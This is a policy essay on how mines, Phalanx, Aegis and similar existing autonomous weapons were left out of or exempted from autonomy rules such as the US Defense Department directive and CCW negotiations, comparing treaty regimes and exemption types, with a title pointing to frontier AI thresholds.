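# How older autonomous weapons were exempted from autonomy rules, and what that suggests for frontier AI thresholds

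## What counts as an autonomous weapon, and how a rule can leave one out

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once someone has activated it, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Armed forces have had such weapons for decades, including land mines and naval guns that fire by themselves at incoming missiles. But governments began formal talks about autonomous weapons only in the 2010s, and for years much of the debate treated them as future technology. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017) reports that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition, and 19 states wanted a "pre-emptive" ban in 2017. *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons and lethal autonomous weapon systems* (Boulanin, Davis and Verbruggen) records that a year later Australia, Israel, South Korea, Russia and the United States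 argued that any concrete action would be "premature". The two sides disagreed about a ban, but both words imply that the weapons did not yet exist. Even the Future of Life Institute's *An introduction to the issue of Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a campaign page arguing that these weapons are already here, dates their first documented use to March 2021.

The new rules left out most weapons that already met the plain definition, and did so in several different ways. Legislators now writing rules for the most capable AI models must likewise decide how to treat models that already exist.

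### Select, engage, activate

The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) covers any weapon that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". For example, an officer on a warship activates an anti-missile gun by switching it to automatic mode. The gun's radar then detects several objects, and its computer calculates that one of them is on course to hit the ship. Singling out that object is selection, and firing at it is engagement. The officer decided that the gun should shoot at incoming missiles in general, without deciding to shoot at this particular one.

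Whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends on who picks the target. A weapon that picks its own is autonomous even if the officer can stop it, though the Department then calls it operator-supervised. If the officer marks one particular aircraft and launches a missile that steers itself there, the missile is only semi-autonomous. The same is true if the officer marks a particular group, such as a given flotilla of enemy ships. Marking "enemy tanks of this model" is not enough, because that is a class of target and the weapon would still have to find the individual tank.

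The meaning of "select" is unclear here. Heather Roff, a researcher on autonomous weapons whom the Future of Life Institute interviewed, asked whether it means anything more than "detect". The answer matters for crude weapons such as mines. A mine goes off under anything heavy enough, so if selecting means choosing among candidates, a mine arguably does not select its targets.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, avoids this problem by defining autonomous weapons by what they do, regardless of how sophisticated they are. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. This means that after a person activates the weapon, information from its sensors triggers the force on the basis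 of a generalised "target profile". The sensors may measure heat, shape, speed, weight, sound or radio signals. The profile may be as elaborate as the radar signature of a type of military vehicle, or as simple as a range of weights. Boulanin and Verbruggen express the mine's profile as a single rule: if the weight on the mine is between X and Y kilograms, detonate. The ICRC accordingly lists mines among the autonomous weapons already in use, but it excludes weapons whose autonomy is limited to navigation or to locking on to a target that someone has already defined.

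Calling a mine or a missile-defence gun "autonomous" fits the ICRC's concern, which in its newest wording is that the user of such a weapon cannot determine in advance who or what it will strike, or exactly when or where (ICRC, 2026). That is as true of a weapon triggered by a pressure plate as of one that uses a neural network. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, likewise holds that an autonomous weapon may contain AI but does not need it. One objection is that this stretches the word too far. Many engineers would call these weapons "automatic" or "automated", because they follow fixed rules and anyone who knows the rules can predict what they will do. They would reserve "autonomous" for a machine that can take a general instruction and work out its own course of action. The distinction makes sense in theory, but Boulanin and Verbruggen found that it has proved hard to measure in practice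 and that experts disagree about where the boundaries lie.

The ICRC's 2026 definition is almost the same as the American one: a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The ICRC wants binding prohibitions, while the Pentagon has written itself a permissive review procedure. On older weapons, they differ mostly in their exceptions.

### The weapons that already fit

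Five classes of weapon appear often in these exceptions. A mine is an explosive charge, usually hidden, that explodes when the presence or weight of a person, vehicle or ship triggers it. A close-in weapon system is a radar-guided gun or missile launcher that destroys incoming missiles at short range; the best known is the American Phalanx. Aegis is a US Navy combat system that connects a warship's radar, computers and missiles and has a fully automatic mode for defence against anti-ship missiles. An anti-radiation loitering munition, such as the Israeli Harpy, circles over an area until it detects an enemy radar's emissions, then dives on the source. A sensor-fuzed submunition is a small munition, released over an area, that detects a vehicle with its own sensors and fires at it.

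The fullest public count of such weapons is now nine years old. Boulanin and Verbruggen compiled it at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) from open sources, including trade guides, company websites, defence publications, interviews and YouTube videos. They focused on twelve large arms-producing countries and looked for three independent sources on each system. They often could not verify what they found, so they graded its reliability, and they did not present the dataset as comprehensive.

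By April 2017 the dataset held 381 military systems with some autonomous function, 175 of them armed. Autonomy played a part in targeting in 154 of the 381. Of those 154, 49 could engage a target without a person's direct involvement. Another 50 used target-recognition software only to help a human operator decide, and for 31 it was unclear from the evidence whether they could fire by themselves. The remaining 24 were surveillance machines, at least 23 of them unarmed.

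The dataset mixes finished designs with projects still in development, so the figure of 49 is not a count of what forces had in service. The ownership figures come closer to that. At least 89 countries had automatic air defence systems in their arsenals, and 63 had deployed more than one type. Such systems go back to the Mark 56, which American laboratories invented during the Second World War. Nearly all the weapons that could fire by themselves were defensive. Boulanin and Verbruggen identified only four offensive loitering weapons in operation that could find, track and attack a target entirely on their own after launch, all of them Israeli.

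Boulanin and Verbruggen's survey left out sensor-fuzed munitions, cruise missiles and torpedoes because cataloguing guided munitions would have been a study in itself. It also does not include mines among its categories of autonomous weapon. The best available count therefore omits two of the five classes above, including mines, the class that has most shaped the law. SIPRI (2026) lists autonomous weapon systems among the arms now in routine use in armed conflicts, but gives no new total to replace the 2017 count.

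### Where states negotiate, and who can say no

The main international forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that opened for signature in 1981. Its parties add a protocol for each kind of weapon they agree to restrict. The five so far cover undetectable fragments, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after a war. In 2016 the parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) to study lethal autonomous weapon systems, or LAWS (Digital Watch, *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*). The group first met in 2017. States outside the treaty and non-governmental organisations can attend, but only the parties make decisions.

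The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. There are 128 parties, according to Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). In 2018, Russia's insistence was enough to cut the group's meeting time for the following year from ten days to seven. In November 2026, Russia and the United States blocked a mandate to negotiate a treaty, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

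A government that can veto a rule can hold out for wording that excludes a weapon it wants to keep. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) argue in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* that the group's long disputes over definitions look technical but reflect states' interests in which types of weapon a future instrument should exclude. In 2025, for example, India, Japan and Singapore wanted the description to cover only weapons that identify, select *and* engage targets. They warned that without "identify", the text might cover guided missiles. New Zealand, Panama, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and others replied that selecting a target already includes identifying it, and that adding the word could narrow the group's work too much.

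### Three ways to be left out

"Exempt" is a loose word for what happened to the older weapons. It covers three different legal results.

A weapon may fall outside a rule's definition of "autonomous". In 2017 the British Ministry of Defence reserved the term for systems that can understand higher-level intent and choose their own course of action, which no mine or radar-guided gun could do. A rule that uses such a definition doesn't apply to these weapons, and nobody has to justify each omission.

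A rule can instead count a weapon as autonomous but exempt it from a particular duty. American policy requires most autonomous weapons to pass a senior review. Three top Pentagon officials must approve the weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. The policy exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against sudden or massed attack, as long as they fire at equipment and not at people. An exempt gun like Phalanx still counts as an autonomous weapon, and the rest of the policy applies to it, including realistic testing, a legal review and the general requirement that commanders can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Officials are also supposed to document why the weapon qualifies for the exemption, and commanders may not modify it or use it outside the exempt role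 without specific approval.

States may also leave the weapon to another treaty. The ICRC describes mines as "unsophisticated" autonomous weapons, and the harm they did led states to write separate instruments for them. The CCW has its own protocol on mines, which the parties later tightened. Because the tightened protocol still did not ban anti-personnel mines, states negotiated the 1997 Anti-Personnel Mine Convention outside the CCW. How well this approach works depends on which states have joined which treaty. The American directive does not apply to mines.

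Mixing these up leads to mistakes. Phalanx needs the Pentagon's exemption only because it is an autonomous weapon, so the exemption can't be used to argue that it isn't one. And mines would not become unregulated just because a new treaty on LAWS omitted them.

### Exempt for being old, or exempt for being a mine

Exemptions also differ in whether they depend on time. Grandfathering exempts things that already existed when a rule took effect, as when an old house does not have to meet a new building code. An exemption by type covers a kind of thing regardless of when it was made.

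The exempt weapons are mostly old designs, but most of the exemptions cover a type of weapon regardless of its age. Neither the American exclusion of mines nor the waiver for defensive weapons has a cut-off date, so a mine designed tomorrow would fall outside the directive just as one from the 1960s does, and a new close-in gun would skip the senior review on the same terms as the first Phalanx. Under grandfathering, the number of exempt weapons would shrink as old ones wore out, but the stock of an exempt type can grow for as long as anyone wants to build more.

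The American policy does grandfather older weapons to a small extent, though it never says so. It requires senior review at two points, formal development and fielding. A weapon that had passed both before the Department issued the first version of the directive, in November 2012, seems never to need approval unless someone modifies it. The GGE's mandate leaves some room for a similar exemption. It concerns "emerging technologies", and a state could argue that a decades-old weapon is no longer emerging, but the phrase sets no date.

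The two devices need different justifications. Grandfathering requires only that people built or bought the weapon in good faith and that changing it now would be expensive. An exemption by type has to rest on something about the weapon that makes later copies as tolerable as the first. The ICRC's account of current practice suggests what that might be. Forces generally use autonomous weapons only against military objects such as missiles, radars and warships, mostly where no civilians are present, and a human operator supervises almost all of them in real time. None of these features depends on the weapon's age. Mines are among the oldest autonomous weapons, and the ICRC singles them out as the ones forces have used with far less restraint and with "unacceptable humanitarian consequences".

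In 2017, Boulanin and Verbruggen expected most states to find most existing systems unproblematic, and urged the Geneva delegates to discuss why, and under what circumstances they would become problematic. Exempting a type of weapon assumes some answer to those questions, even if nobody has written it down. That answer can go out of date, because much of the reassurance about these weapons comes from how forces have used them rather than how they are built. The ICRC already sees militaries taking an interest in using autonomous weapons, including loitering munitions, against more kinds of target and in more situations.

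## Mines: excluded by name and left to their own treaties

The American directive begins with a list of seven things to which it "does not apply", and the fifth is "Mines". The US Department of Defense gives no reason for the exclusion, does not define the word, and sets no limit on how sophisticated a mine may be. The exclusion covers both a small box that explodes when someone steps on it and a capsule moored in deep water that listens for submarines and launches a homing torpedo at them.

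### From pressure plates to torpedoes

In the simplest mine, a foot or a wheel presses a plate that sets off the charge. In a tripwire mine, the victim pulls a wire instead. Human Rights Watch (2022) found both kinds in Ukraine, where most of the hand-laid mines it identified were Soviet designs with factory markings from the 1970s and 1980s. It also listed a newer Russian mine, the POM-3, whose seismic sensor picks up vibrations in the ground, so a person can set it off without touching any part of it.

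Many sea mines also work without contact. A steel hull distorts the Earth's magnetic field and a ship's engines make noise, so a mine with a magnetic or acoustic sensor can react to a vessel passing nearby. Navies call these influence mines. Their makers or users decide in advance which signals will trigger them, and that setting is what the ICRC calls a target profile.

The profile can be quite specific. During the Cold War the US Navy's standard anti-submarine mine was the Mk 60 CAPTOR, short for "encapsulated torpedo". According to the VP-4 Association, a naval veterans' group, it had enough computing power to tell a submarine from a surface ship by sound. When a submarine came close, the mine released a modified Mk 46 torpedo, which followed the sound to the hull. The advantage of using a torpedo is longer range, according to FAS's *Introduction to Naval Weapons Engineering*. CAPTOR is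 not among the mines that the US Navy (2025) lists as in service, but the Navy is developing a similar mine, Hammerhead, which also waits on a mooring, detects passing submarines and launches a torpedo at them.

The nearest equivalent on land is a Russian anti-vehicle mine, the PTKM-1R, which attacks from above. Senft's *Russian PTKM-1R Top-attack Anti-vehicle Mine Documented in Ukraine (2022)* describes how it works. The mine's acoustic and seismic sensors can detect a vehicle about 100 metres away, and it compares the sound and vibration with a database of signatures. Once the target is within 50 metres, the mine calculates a flight path, tilts towards the vehicle and launches a submunition about 30 metres into the air. The submunition scans the ground with infrared and radar sensors. When it is over the vehicle, it fires a metal slug into the roof, where the armour is usually thinnest.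 Forces News' *The PTKM-1R* reports that the mine is designed to ignore civilian vehicles and less important military ones.

The United States had built a very similar mine decades earlier. The M93 Hornet used the same types of sensor over about the same range. It cost $119,190 apiece in 1996, and the programme ended the following year after 441 had been built. Senft reports that a human operator had to confirm the Hornet's shot through a remote-control unit. That was a design choice. The directive would not require such confirmation in a new American mine of this kind, because the directive does not apply to mines.

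### What one word excludes

The directive does not apply to mines at all, so they are exempt from all its requirements, including those on realistic testing and on leaving room for human judgment. The directive does cover Phalanx, the close-in gun, and exempts it only from the senior review.

The directive exempts all mines, however sophisticated, and its list of exclusions has a separate entry for "unguided munitions". An ordinary landmine is unguided, so it would arguably be exempt even if the list did not mention mines. On that reading, the entry for mines matters mainly for those such as CAPTOR and the PTKM-1R, which launch a munition at a target. These mines most resemble the weapons the directive does regulate, since it expressly applies to "guided munitions that are capable of automated target selection". The likeliest defence of the exclusion, that mines are too crude for an autonomy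 policy to add much, therefore fits these mines poorly. The drafters may simply have regarded mines as a subject with its own rules and specialists.

Excluding mines by name also makes the directive's coverage depend heavily on what people call a weapon. Senft notes that the Hornet's warhead derived from Skeet, a submunition that aircraft release from cluster bombs. Both used sensors to find a vehicle and fired a similar slug at it. The Hornet would now be outside the directive because it waited on the ground and was therefore a mine, but Skeet, which fell from an aircraft, would have to qualify for another exception. A drone that landed beside a road and waited for a tank would raise the same problem, and the directive's glossary would not help anyone decide whether it had become a mine.

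The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) counts anti-personnel and anti-vehicle mines among the most common weapons with autonomous functions, and describes them as weapons that, "once activated, operate autonomously based on trigger mechanisms". This does not contradict the Pentagon's directive. The directive's scope paragraph excludes mines, so its definition of an autonomous weapon is never applied to them. The Pentagon never denied that mines are autonomous, and the directive is not proof that they aren't.

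### Whether a mine selects anything

A mine might also fall outside a rule on autonomous weapons because it doesn't meet the definition. It certainly engages targets, but whether it selects them depends on whether "select" means anything more than "detect", a question Heather Roff has raised.

The argument that anti-personnel mines do not select targets starts from how they work. In a guide to the mine ban, the ICRC calls them "victim" actuated, unlike most other weapons, which someone has to aim and fire. A soldier chooses where to put the mine and the victim sets it off, without anyone or anything picking that person out. The Stimson Center, an American think tank, writes that an anti-personnel mine "cannot distinguish between a soldier and a child", and it is hard to see how something that cannot distinguish could be choosing. Both organizations were arguing about the harm mines do, not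 the meaning of "select", but the argument relies on the facts they describe.

The ICRC takes the opposite view in its definition of autonomous weapons, under which any match with a target profile is enough. This view has some merit even for a pressure plate. A plate that needs the weight of a vehicle to trigger it lets people walk over it unharmed, so it sorts targets, though very roughly. One could object that a doorbell sorts visitors in the same sense, by whether they press hard enough.

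It is much clearer that the newer mines select targets. On its *PTKM-1R* sales page, Russia's state arms exporter, Rosoboronexport, advertises the mine as "capable of selecting what armoured vehicle to hit". The page is poor evidence of how well the mine tells vehicles apart, but decent evidence of what its makers were trying to build. The directive's glossary defines target selection as identifying an individual target, or a specific group of targets, for engagement. A mine that matches one vehicle against a database and then launches at it meets that definition, as did CAPTOR when it told a submarine from a ship.

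Some mines seem to select their targets, and others arguably don't. Selection would therefore be a bad test for deciding which mines need rules. A definition that required real discrimination would exempt mines that aren't designed to distinguish a soldier from a farmer, while covering the more careful designs.

### What the mine treaties require

The argument for keeping mines out of autonomy rules is strongest where they already have rules of their own. Two treaties matter most.

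The older treaty is the United Nations' *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines, Booby-Traps* (1996), usually called Amended Protocol II of the CCW. It tightened the original mines protocol and, according to UNODA's *CCW Amended Protocol II*, entered into force on 3 December 1998. It allows mines but regulates their use on land. Whoever lays them must record where they are, take feasible precautions to protect civilians, and clear or secure them once the fighting stops. Anti-personnel mines must contain enough metal, or something equivalent, for an ordinary detector to find them.

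Anti-personnel mines must also stop working after a set time, unless soldiers fence, mark and monitor the minefield. At least 90% must self-destruct within 30 days. A back-up feature, such as a battery that runs down, must ensure that no more than one in a thousand still works after 120 days.

The protocol grandfathers some older mines, which is rare in this field. A state that could not immediately meet the self-destruction standard could defer it for mines made before the protocol entered into force, but only for nine years, ending in December 2007. During the deferral, the state had to minimize its use of those mines as far as feasible. States could also defer the detectability requirement for mines made before 1997. Mines made before the protocol entered into force are permanently exempt from the requirement to carry a serial or lot number, a country of origin and a date of manufacture.

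The states that wanted a complete ban then wrote their own treaty. The United Nations' *Convention on the Prohibition of the Use, Stockpiling, Production and Transfer*, better known as the Mine Ban Convention, dates from 1997 and covers only anti-personnel mines. It treats old mines the opposite way from the protocol. Members must destroy their stockpiles within four years and clear mines already in the ground within ten, though they can apply for more time for clearance. They may keep only the few mines they need for training and developing clearance techniques, and they cannot join with reservations.

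The convention defines an anti-personnel mine as one designed to go off at the "presence, proximity or contact of a person", and whose explosion will kill, wound or disable someone. The type of sensor makes no difference. A mine that used a camera and a neural network to recognise a soldier would be just as illegal as one with a spring and a plate, so the drafters did not have to foresee either. The definition also depends on whether a person controls the detonation. Human Rights Watch's list from Ukraine includes the MON-50, a fragmentation mine that works either with a tripwire or on command. It fits the definition when used with the tripwire, but not when a soldier watches and fires it, because the victim's presence does not set it off. The convention never mentions autonomy, but it is arguably the closest states have come to agreeing a ban on a class of autonomous weapon.

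A trigger test needs a rule for weapons with two triggers. Many anti-vehicle mines carry an anti-handling device, a second fuze that goes off when someone tampers with the mine. Although a person sets off this fuze, the convention provides that a mine designed for vehicles does not become an anti-personnel mine because it has such a device. Landmine Monitor's *Antivehicle Mines with Antihandling Devices*, a fact sheet from a group that tracks compliance, sets out the two definitions that produce this result. The device has to respond to an attempt to tamper with the mine or "otherwise intentionally disturb" it. On a plain reading, this clause does not cover a fuze so sensitive that someone could set it off by accident.

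### What the treaties leave uncovered

Between them the treaties deal thoroughly with one kind of mine and lightly with the rest.

| Kind of mine | 1996 protocol | 1997 convention |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-personnel | Must be detectable, and must self-destruct unless in a fenced, marked and monitored area | Banned |
| Anti-vehicle, delivered from a distance | Must self-destruct or neutralise itself "to the extent feasible" | Not covered |
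| Anti-vehicle, laid by hand | General rules on recording, precautions and clearance, but no limit on how long it stays live | Not covered |
| Anti-ship and anti-submarine, at sea | Not covered | Not covered |

Anti-vehicle mines are the larger gap on land. A bus can set one off just as a tank can, and Norwegian People's Aid, which clears both anti-vehicle and anti-personnel mines, reports in *Anti-Personnel Landmines and Anti-Vehicle Mines* that both cause "massive civilian harm". The PTKM-1R is in the least regulated group on land because soldiers still place it by hand. It destroys itself after one to ten days, but the protocol does not require this feature.

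The gap is wider at sea, because the protocol expressly excludes anti-ship mines and the convention covers only mines that people set off. The much older Hague Convention VIII of 1907 has rules on mines, but they deal with mines that explode on contact, and its drafters could not have had in mind a mine that classifies sounds.

The treaties also have a different purpose from an autonomy rule, which weakens the argument for excluding mines even where the treaties apply. They regulate where forces put mines, how long the mines last and who clears them. That made sense for weapons whose danger came from lying in the ground for decades. With a PTKM-1R, it also matters whether the signature database can distinguish a tank from a tractor, and whether an enemy could fool it. The protocol prohibits indiscriminate placement but does not require anyone to test the recognition software. The American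 directive requires such tests, under realistic conditions and against adaptive adversaries, but exempts mines.

Some of the directive's requirements could sensibly apply to mines. It requires a weapon to finish its engagements within the time and area that the commander intended, or else to stop or get further input from an operator. A reliable self-destruct timer would meet much of that requirement, and the Hornet already had a link to an operator. Much of the directive could not sensibly apply to a mine set off by a pressure plate, because no operator monitors it, but that is a reason to exempt only mines of that kind.

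### Who is still bound

The Mine Ban Convention, the stricter of the two treaties, has never bound every country. Landmine Monitor (2025) counted 166 countries in it and 31 outside. Two of the countries outside, Russia and Myanmar, were using anti-personnel mines extensively.

Five members have since left the Mine Ban Treaty. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania submitted their withdrawals on 27 June 2025, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August, according to Human Rights Watch (2025). Each withdrawal took effect six months later, ending with Poland's on 20 February 2026 (Global Rift, *The Ottawa Treaty at 29*, 2026). All five cited the threat from Russia. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, calls this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty, and reports that Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to start making mines again. A country that leaves the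 ban is bound only by the other mine treaties it has joined, at best the 1996 protocol.

A state at war cannot complete a withdrawal from the convention until the war ends, and in July 2025 Ukraine announced that it would instead "suspend the operation" of the convention, which the convention does not provide for. The other members rejected the move at their meeting in December 2025, which Ukraine did not attend, and a year later Ukraine still described the convention as suspended.

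Casualties have meanwhile been rising. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that mines and other explosives left behind by war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the highest annual total since 2020. The figure does not show how many of these casualties were due to mines alone, still less to the new withdrawals, the first of which took effect only in the last days of that year.

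The United States never joined the convention, though it accepts the 1996 protocol. Its landmine policy has changed with its presidents. The Obama administration limited the use of anti-personnel mines to the Korean peninsula, and the Trump administration cancelled that limit in January 2020 (Abramson, 2020, *U.S. to Allow Expanded Landmine Use*). President Biden brought back a restrictive policy in 2022. On 2 December 2025 the Pentagon, by then renamed the Department of War, rescinded its rules for carrying out that policy and issued interim ones.

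The interim rules in the US Department of War's *Review of the Department of War's Policy on Landmines* (2025) set no geographic limits. Regional and functional commanders may authorise mines in "major contingencies or other exceptional circumstances" and notify the Secretary afterwards. Some restrictions go further than the protocol. American forces may use only mines that self-destruct within 30 days and have a back-up that deactivates them, and this applies to hand-laid anti-vehicle mines too. The Stimson Center, criticising an earlier Trump policy that relied on the same features, called the idea of a non-persistent mine artificial because some mechanisms will fail. It also pointed out that the American stock dates from 1997 or before and that nobody can predict its failure rate with confidence.

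The memo ordered a review within 90 days, so a recommendation was due by early March 2026. No replacement policy seems to have appeared since, and the interim rules, which apply only to landmines, last until the Secretary signs one. Hammerhead is outside the landmine policy and both mine treaties because it works at sea, and outside the autonomy directive because it is a mine. The Pentagon must still review whether Hammerhead is lawful, as it does with other weapons, but none of these four sets of rules requires anyone to show that the mine can tell one submarine from another.

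## Phalanx and Aegis: counted as autonomous but excused from senior review

The Pentagon's directive doesn't cover mines, but it does cover Phalanx and Aegis, which it classes as operator-supervised autonomous weapons. Because it excuses them from the senior review, people often assume that the Pentagon doesn't regard them as autonomous. Even Human Rights Watch, in a detailed review of the 2023 text, calls the excused defences "semi-autonomous".

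The Pentagon wrote its definition of autonomous weapons after surveying how American forces used advanced weapons. In 2024, the United States told the UN Secretary-General that the definition was "intended to describe weapons like" Aegis and Phalanx, so the two systems were models for the definition rather than borderline cases.

### An engagement by Phalanx

Phalanx is a six-barrelled 20-millimetre gun that shares a mount with two radars. The first radar searches the area around the ship. When it detects something, the computer checks whether the object is coming closer, whether it could still turn in time to hit the ship, and whether its speed is within limits the crew can adjust. If the object passes every check, the second radar locks on, and once the target is in range, the gun fires at up to 4,500 rounds a minute. The radar tracks both the target and the bullets, and the computer uses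 the gap between them to correct the aim as the gun fires. When the target breaks up or no longer passes the checks, the gun stops and the search starts again.

None of these checks identifies the target. Phalanx does not send the coded radio query that militaries use to tell friend from foe, so a friendly aircraft on the wrong course can meet the same criteria as a missile.

In automatic mode the gun carries out the whole sequence by itself, and the operator can order it to hold fire or take it out of automatic. In manual mode the computer does everything up to the shot and then recommends firing, but someone has to press the button. Newer versions also have a mode for small boats and slow aircraft, in which a sailor picks the target with a thermal camera.

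The gun is effective to about 1.5 kilometres, a distance that a missile flying just below the speed of sound covers in about five seconds. An operator could stop an engagement in that time but could hardly judge whether to do so. The most important decision is therefore when to switch automatic mode on. Leaving it off is also dangerous. In May 1987 two Iraqi missiles hit the frigate USS Stark and killed 37 sailors while the ship's Phalanx was on standby.

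### An engagement by Aegis

Aegis missiles reach much further than Phalanx rounds, so the crew usually has more time and more to decide. The ship's main radar detects an object and starts a track, a running record of its position, speed, height and heading. The system also sends a friend-or-foe query. Operators use this information to label the track friendly, unknown or hostile, or the computer labels it under rules they have set. The computer then ranks the threats and calculates which missile could reach each one. After launch, the ship sends the missile course corrections. In the last seconds, another radar beam lights up the target, and the missile homes in on the reflection.

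The crew decides how much of this to automate by writing doctrine statements. A statement might cover any object that approaches from a given direction, low and fast, without identifying itself as friendly. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, describes Aegis's modes in his book *Army of None* (2018). In manual mode, people carry out the engagement step by step. The semi-automatic and Auto SM modes automate more of the work, but a person must still act to fire. In Auto-Special mode, Aegis fires at anything that matches an active doctrine statement unless someone stops it. A physical key can also block every launch.

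Aegis meets the US Department of Defense's definition of an autonomous weapon only in its Auto-Special mode, which a crew may seldom use. This does not change its legal status, because the department applies the rules for autonomous weapons to any weapon that has both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes.

### What the senior review involves

Before formal development, a weapon needs approval from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. It needs a second approval before fielding, when the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official in charge of the policy, told reporters that the directive does not cover laboratory work and field experiments that come before these stages, according to the defence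 news site Breaking Defense.

At the first stage, the officials check that the design allows for human judgment, that the weapon will operate only within the time and area its commander intended, and that there are plans for realistic tests. They also need a preliminary legal review. At the second stage, they look for results, including proof that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it behaves in unintended ways.

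Four kinds of weapon are exempt from this review. Two are semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode and autonomous weapons, such as jammers, that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. The other two are kinds of operator-supervised defence. Phalanx and Aegis fall under the older of these two exemptions, which covers bases and crewed ships and vehicles. It applies only to "local defense to intercept attempted time-critical or saturation attacks". A time-critical attack leaves too little time for a person to approve each shot, and a saturation attack involves more missiles than people can handle one by one.

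Even for a weapon with no exemption, any of the senior officials involved may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the review in cases of "urgent military need".

Exempt weapons must still meet the directive's general duties, which cover most of what the review covers. But the review before development also checks whether the weapon's design and planned use account for "risks to non-targets", and none of the general duties addresses this as explicitly. This may be the most important check in the review for a weapon that fires at fast objects in crowded skies.

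The Pentagon says so little about the reviews that it is hard to tell how much the exemption matters in practice. In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to undergo one. By January 2023 officials would not comment on individual weapons, and DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) found them no more forthcoming that October. If the 2019 statement was complete, no other weapon went through the review that Phalanx and Aegis were excused from for at least its first six years, so the review did not block or delay any weapon in that time.

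### How the exemption grew between 2012 and 2023

The US Department of Defense wrote the first exemption for defensive weapons in 2012 and revised it in January 2023.

| | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted targets of an exempt supervised weapon | Anything except people | Materiel, meaning equipment |
| Defence of bases | "Manned installations" | Bases with personnel, even if the weapon is somewhere else on a network |
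| Defence of crewed ships and vehicles | From on board | From on board or over a network |
| Defence of uncrewed ships and vehicles | No exemption | Exempt, if the vehicle or vessel is on operational deployment |
| Who approves weapons that are not exempt | Two under secretaries and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Two under secretaries and the vice chairman |
| Waiver for urgent need | Could not remove the legal review | No such limit, though a separate paragraph still requires legal reviews |

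The change from "not humans" to "materiel" is smaller than it looks. Under both versions, autonomous weapons that target people don't qualify for the exemption and must go through senior review, but they aren't banned. Neither version protects people inside targeted equipment, since an aircraft is materiel whether or not it has a pilot.

Networked defence matters more. The 2012 wording covered a ship defending itself from on board, but did not clearly cover an Aegis cruiser automatically defending the carrier beside it, which is a large part of the cruiser's job. The 2023 wording makes defending the carrier easier to justify and also lets the supervisor be far from the weapon. Breaking Defense concluded that if the network went down and nobody was on site, the weapon could still fire.

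The directive's glossary gives some reason to doubt that. A weapon counts as operator-supervised only if its design lets operators end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", even when the weapon fails. The listed causes of failure include jamming and degraded communications. A remote launcher that kept firing after losing its link would be hard to fit under that definition. But the directive doesn't specify what a launcher should do when it loses its link, and the officials deciding whether it qualifies could read the definition more loosely.

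The exemption for weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles is a bigger departure. It omits the wording about local defence and about time-critical or saturation attacks, so it requires only that an operator supervises, that the target is equipment, and that the weapon is "defending" something. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that "defending" was "doing a ton of work". A robot dog carrying supplies could have an automatic cannon for its own protection, wander near enemy tanks and open fire without senior approval. The original justification is also weaker here, because a slow response to a missile can lead to hundreds of deaths on a crewed ship but only to the loss of the boat if nobody is aboard.

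Pentagon officials played this down. One called the update "a clarification, not a major change", in an article reprinted in Army Recognition's *US DoD updates autonomy in weapons system directive*. According to Breaking Defense, Horowitz said the update did not change the approval requirements and attributed its timing to a rule that the department must renew or cancel its directives every ten years. He was right that the review itself stayed much the same, but more weapons could now skip it.

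Klare (2023), in *Pentagon Seeks to Facilitate Autonomous Weapons Deployment*, wrote that the revision "seems designed to facilitate" bringing such weapons into service. Scharre viewed the new procedures more favourably. The old directive required a review without explaining how to get one, and the new version added a flow chart and a working group to advise programme managers.

Human Rights Watch largely accepted the exemption for defences against equipment, which it said "may be legitimate". It objected to the rest of the text, which still allows the waiver, leaves "appropriate levels of human judgment" undefined, and does not make clear who decides whether a weapon needs review. The 2012 text required measures to "ensure" that weapons worked as expected, while the new one calls for "sufficient confidence". The new text also removed several mentions of "control". An official said the word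 had raised questions about how control differed from judgment, and that removing it was more accurate.

Human Rights Watch also objected to the new definition of an "unintended engagement", the kind of error the directive is meant to prevent. The definition changed from a use of force "resulting in damage to" people or objects that operators had not meant to target in 2012 to a use of force "against" them in 2023. Human Rights Watch feared that the policy would now ignore accidental harm around a legitimate target, while the Pentagon official said the aim was to broaden the definition. The worry is partly justified, because although the 2023 definition still includes "unacceptable levels of collateral damage", somebody now has to judge such harm unacceptable before it counts. One of the Phalanx accidents shows how this change could matter.

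### "Without controversy"

In the 2024 submission, the United States wrote that forces had employed Aegis and Phalanx "for decades without controversy". Three pages later, it made the narrower claim that states had used weapons such as Aegis and Patriot "without legal controversy". Patriot is the US Army's ground-based system for shooting down aircraft and ballistic missiles. The broader claim is hard to reconcile with the record.

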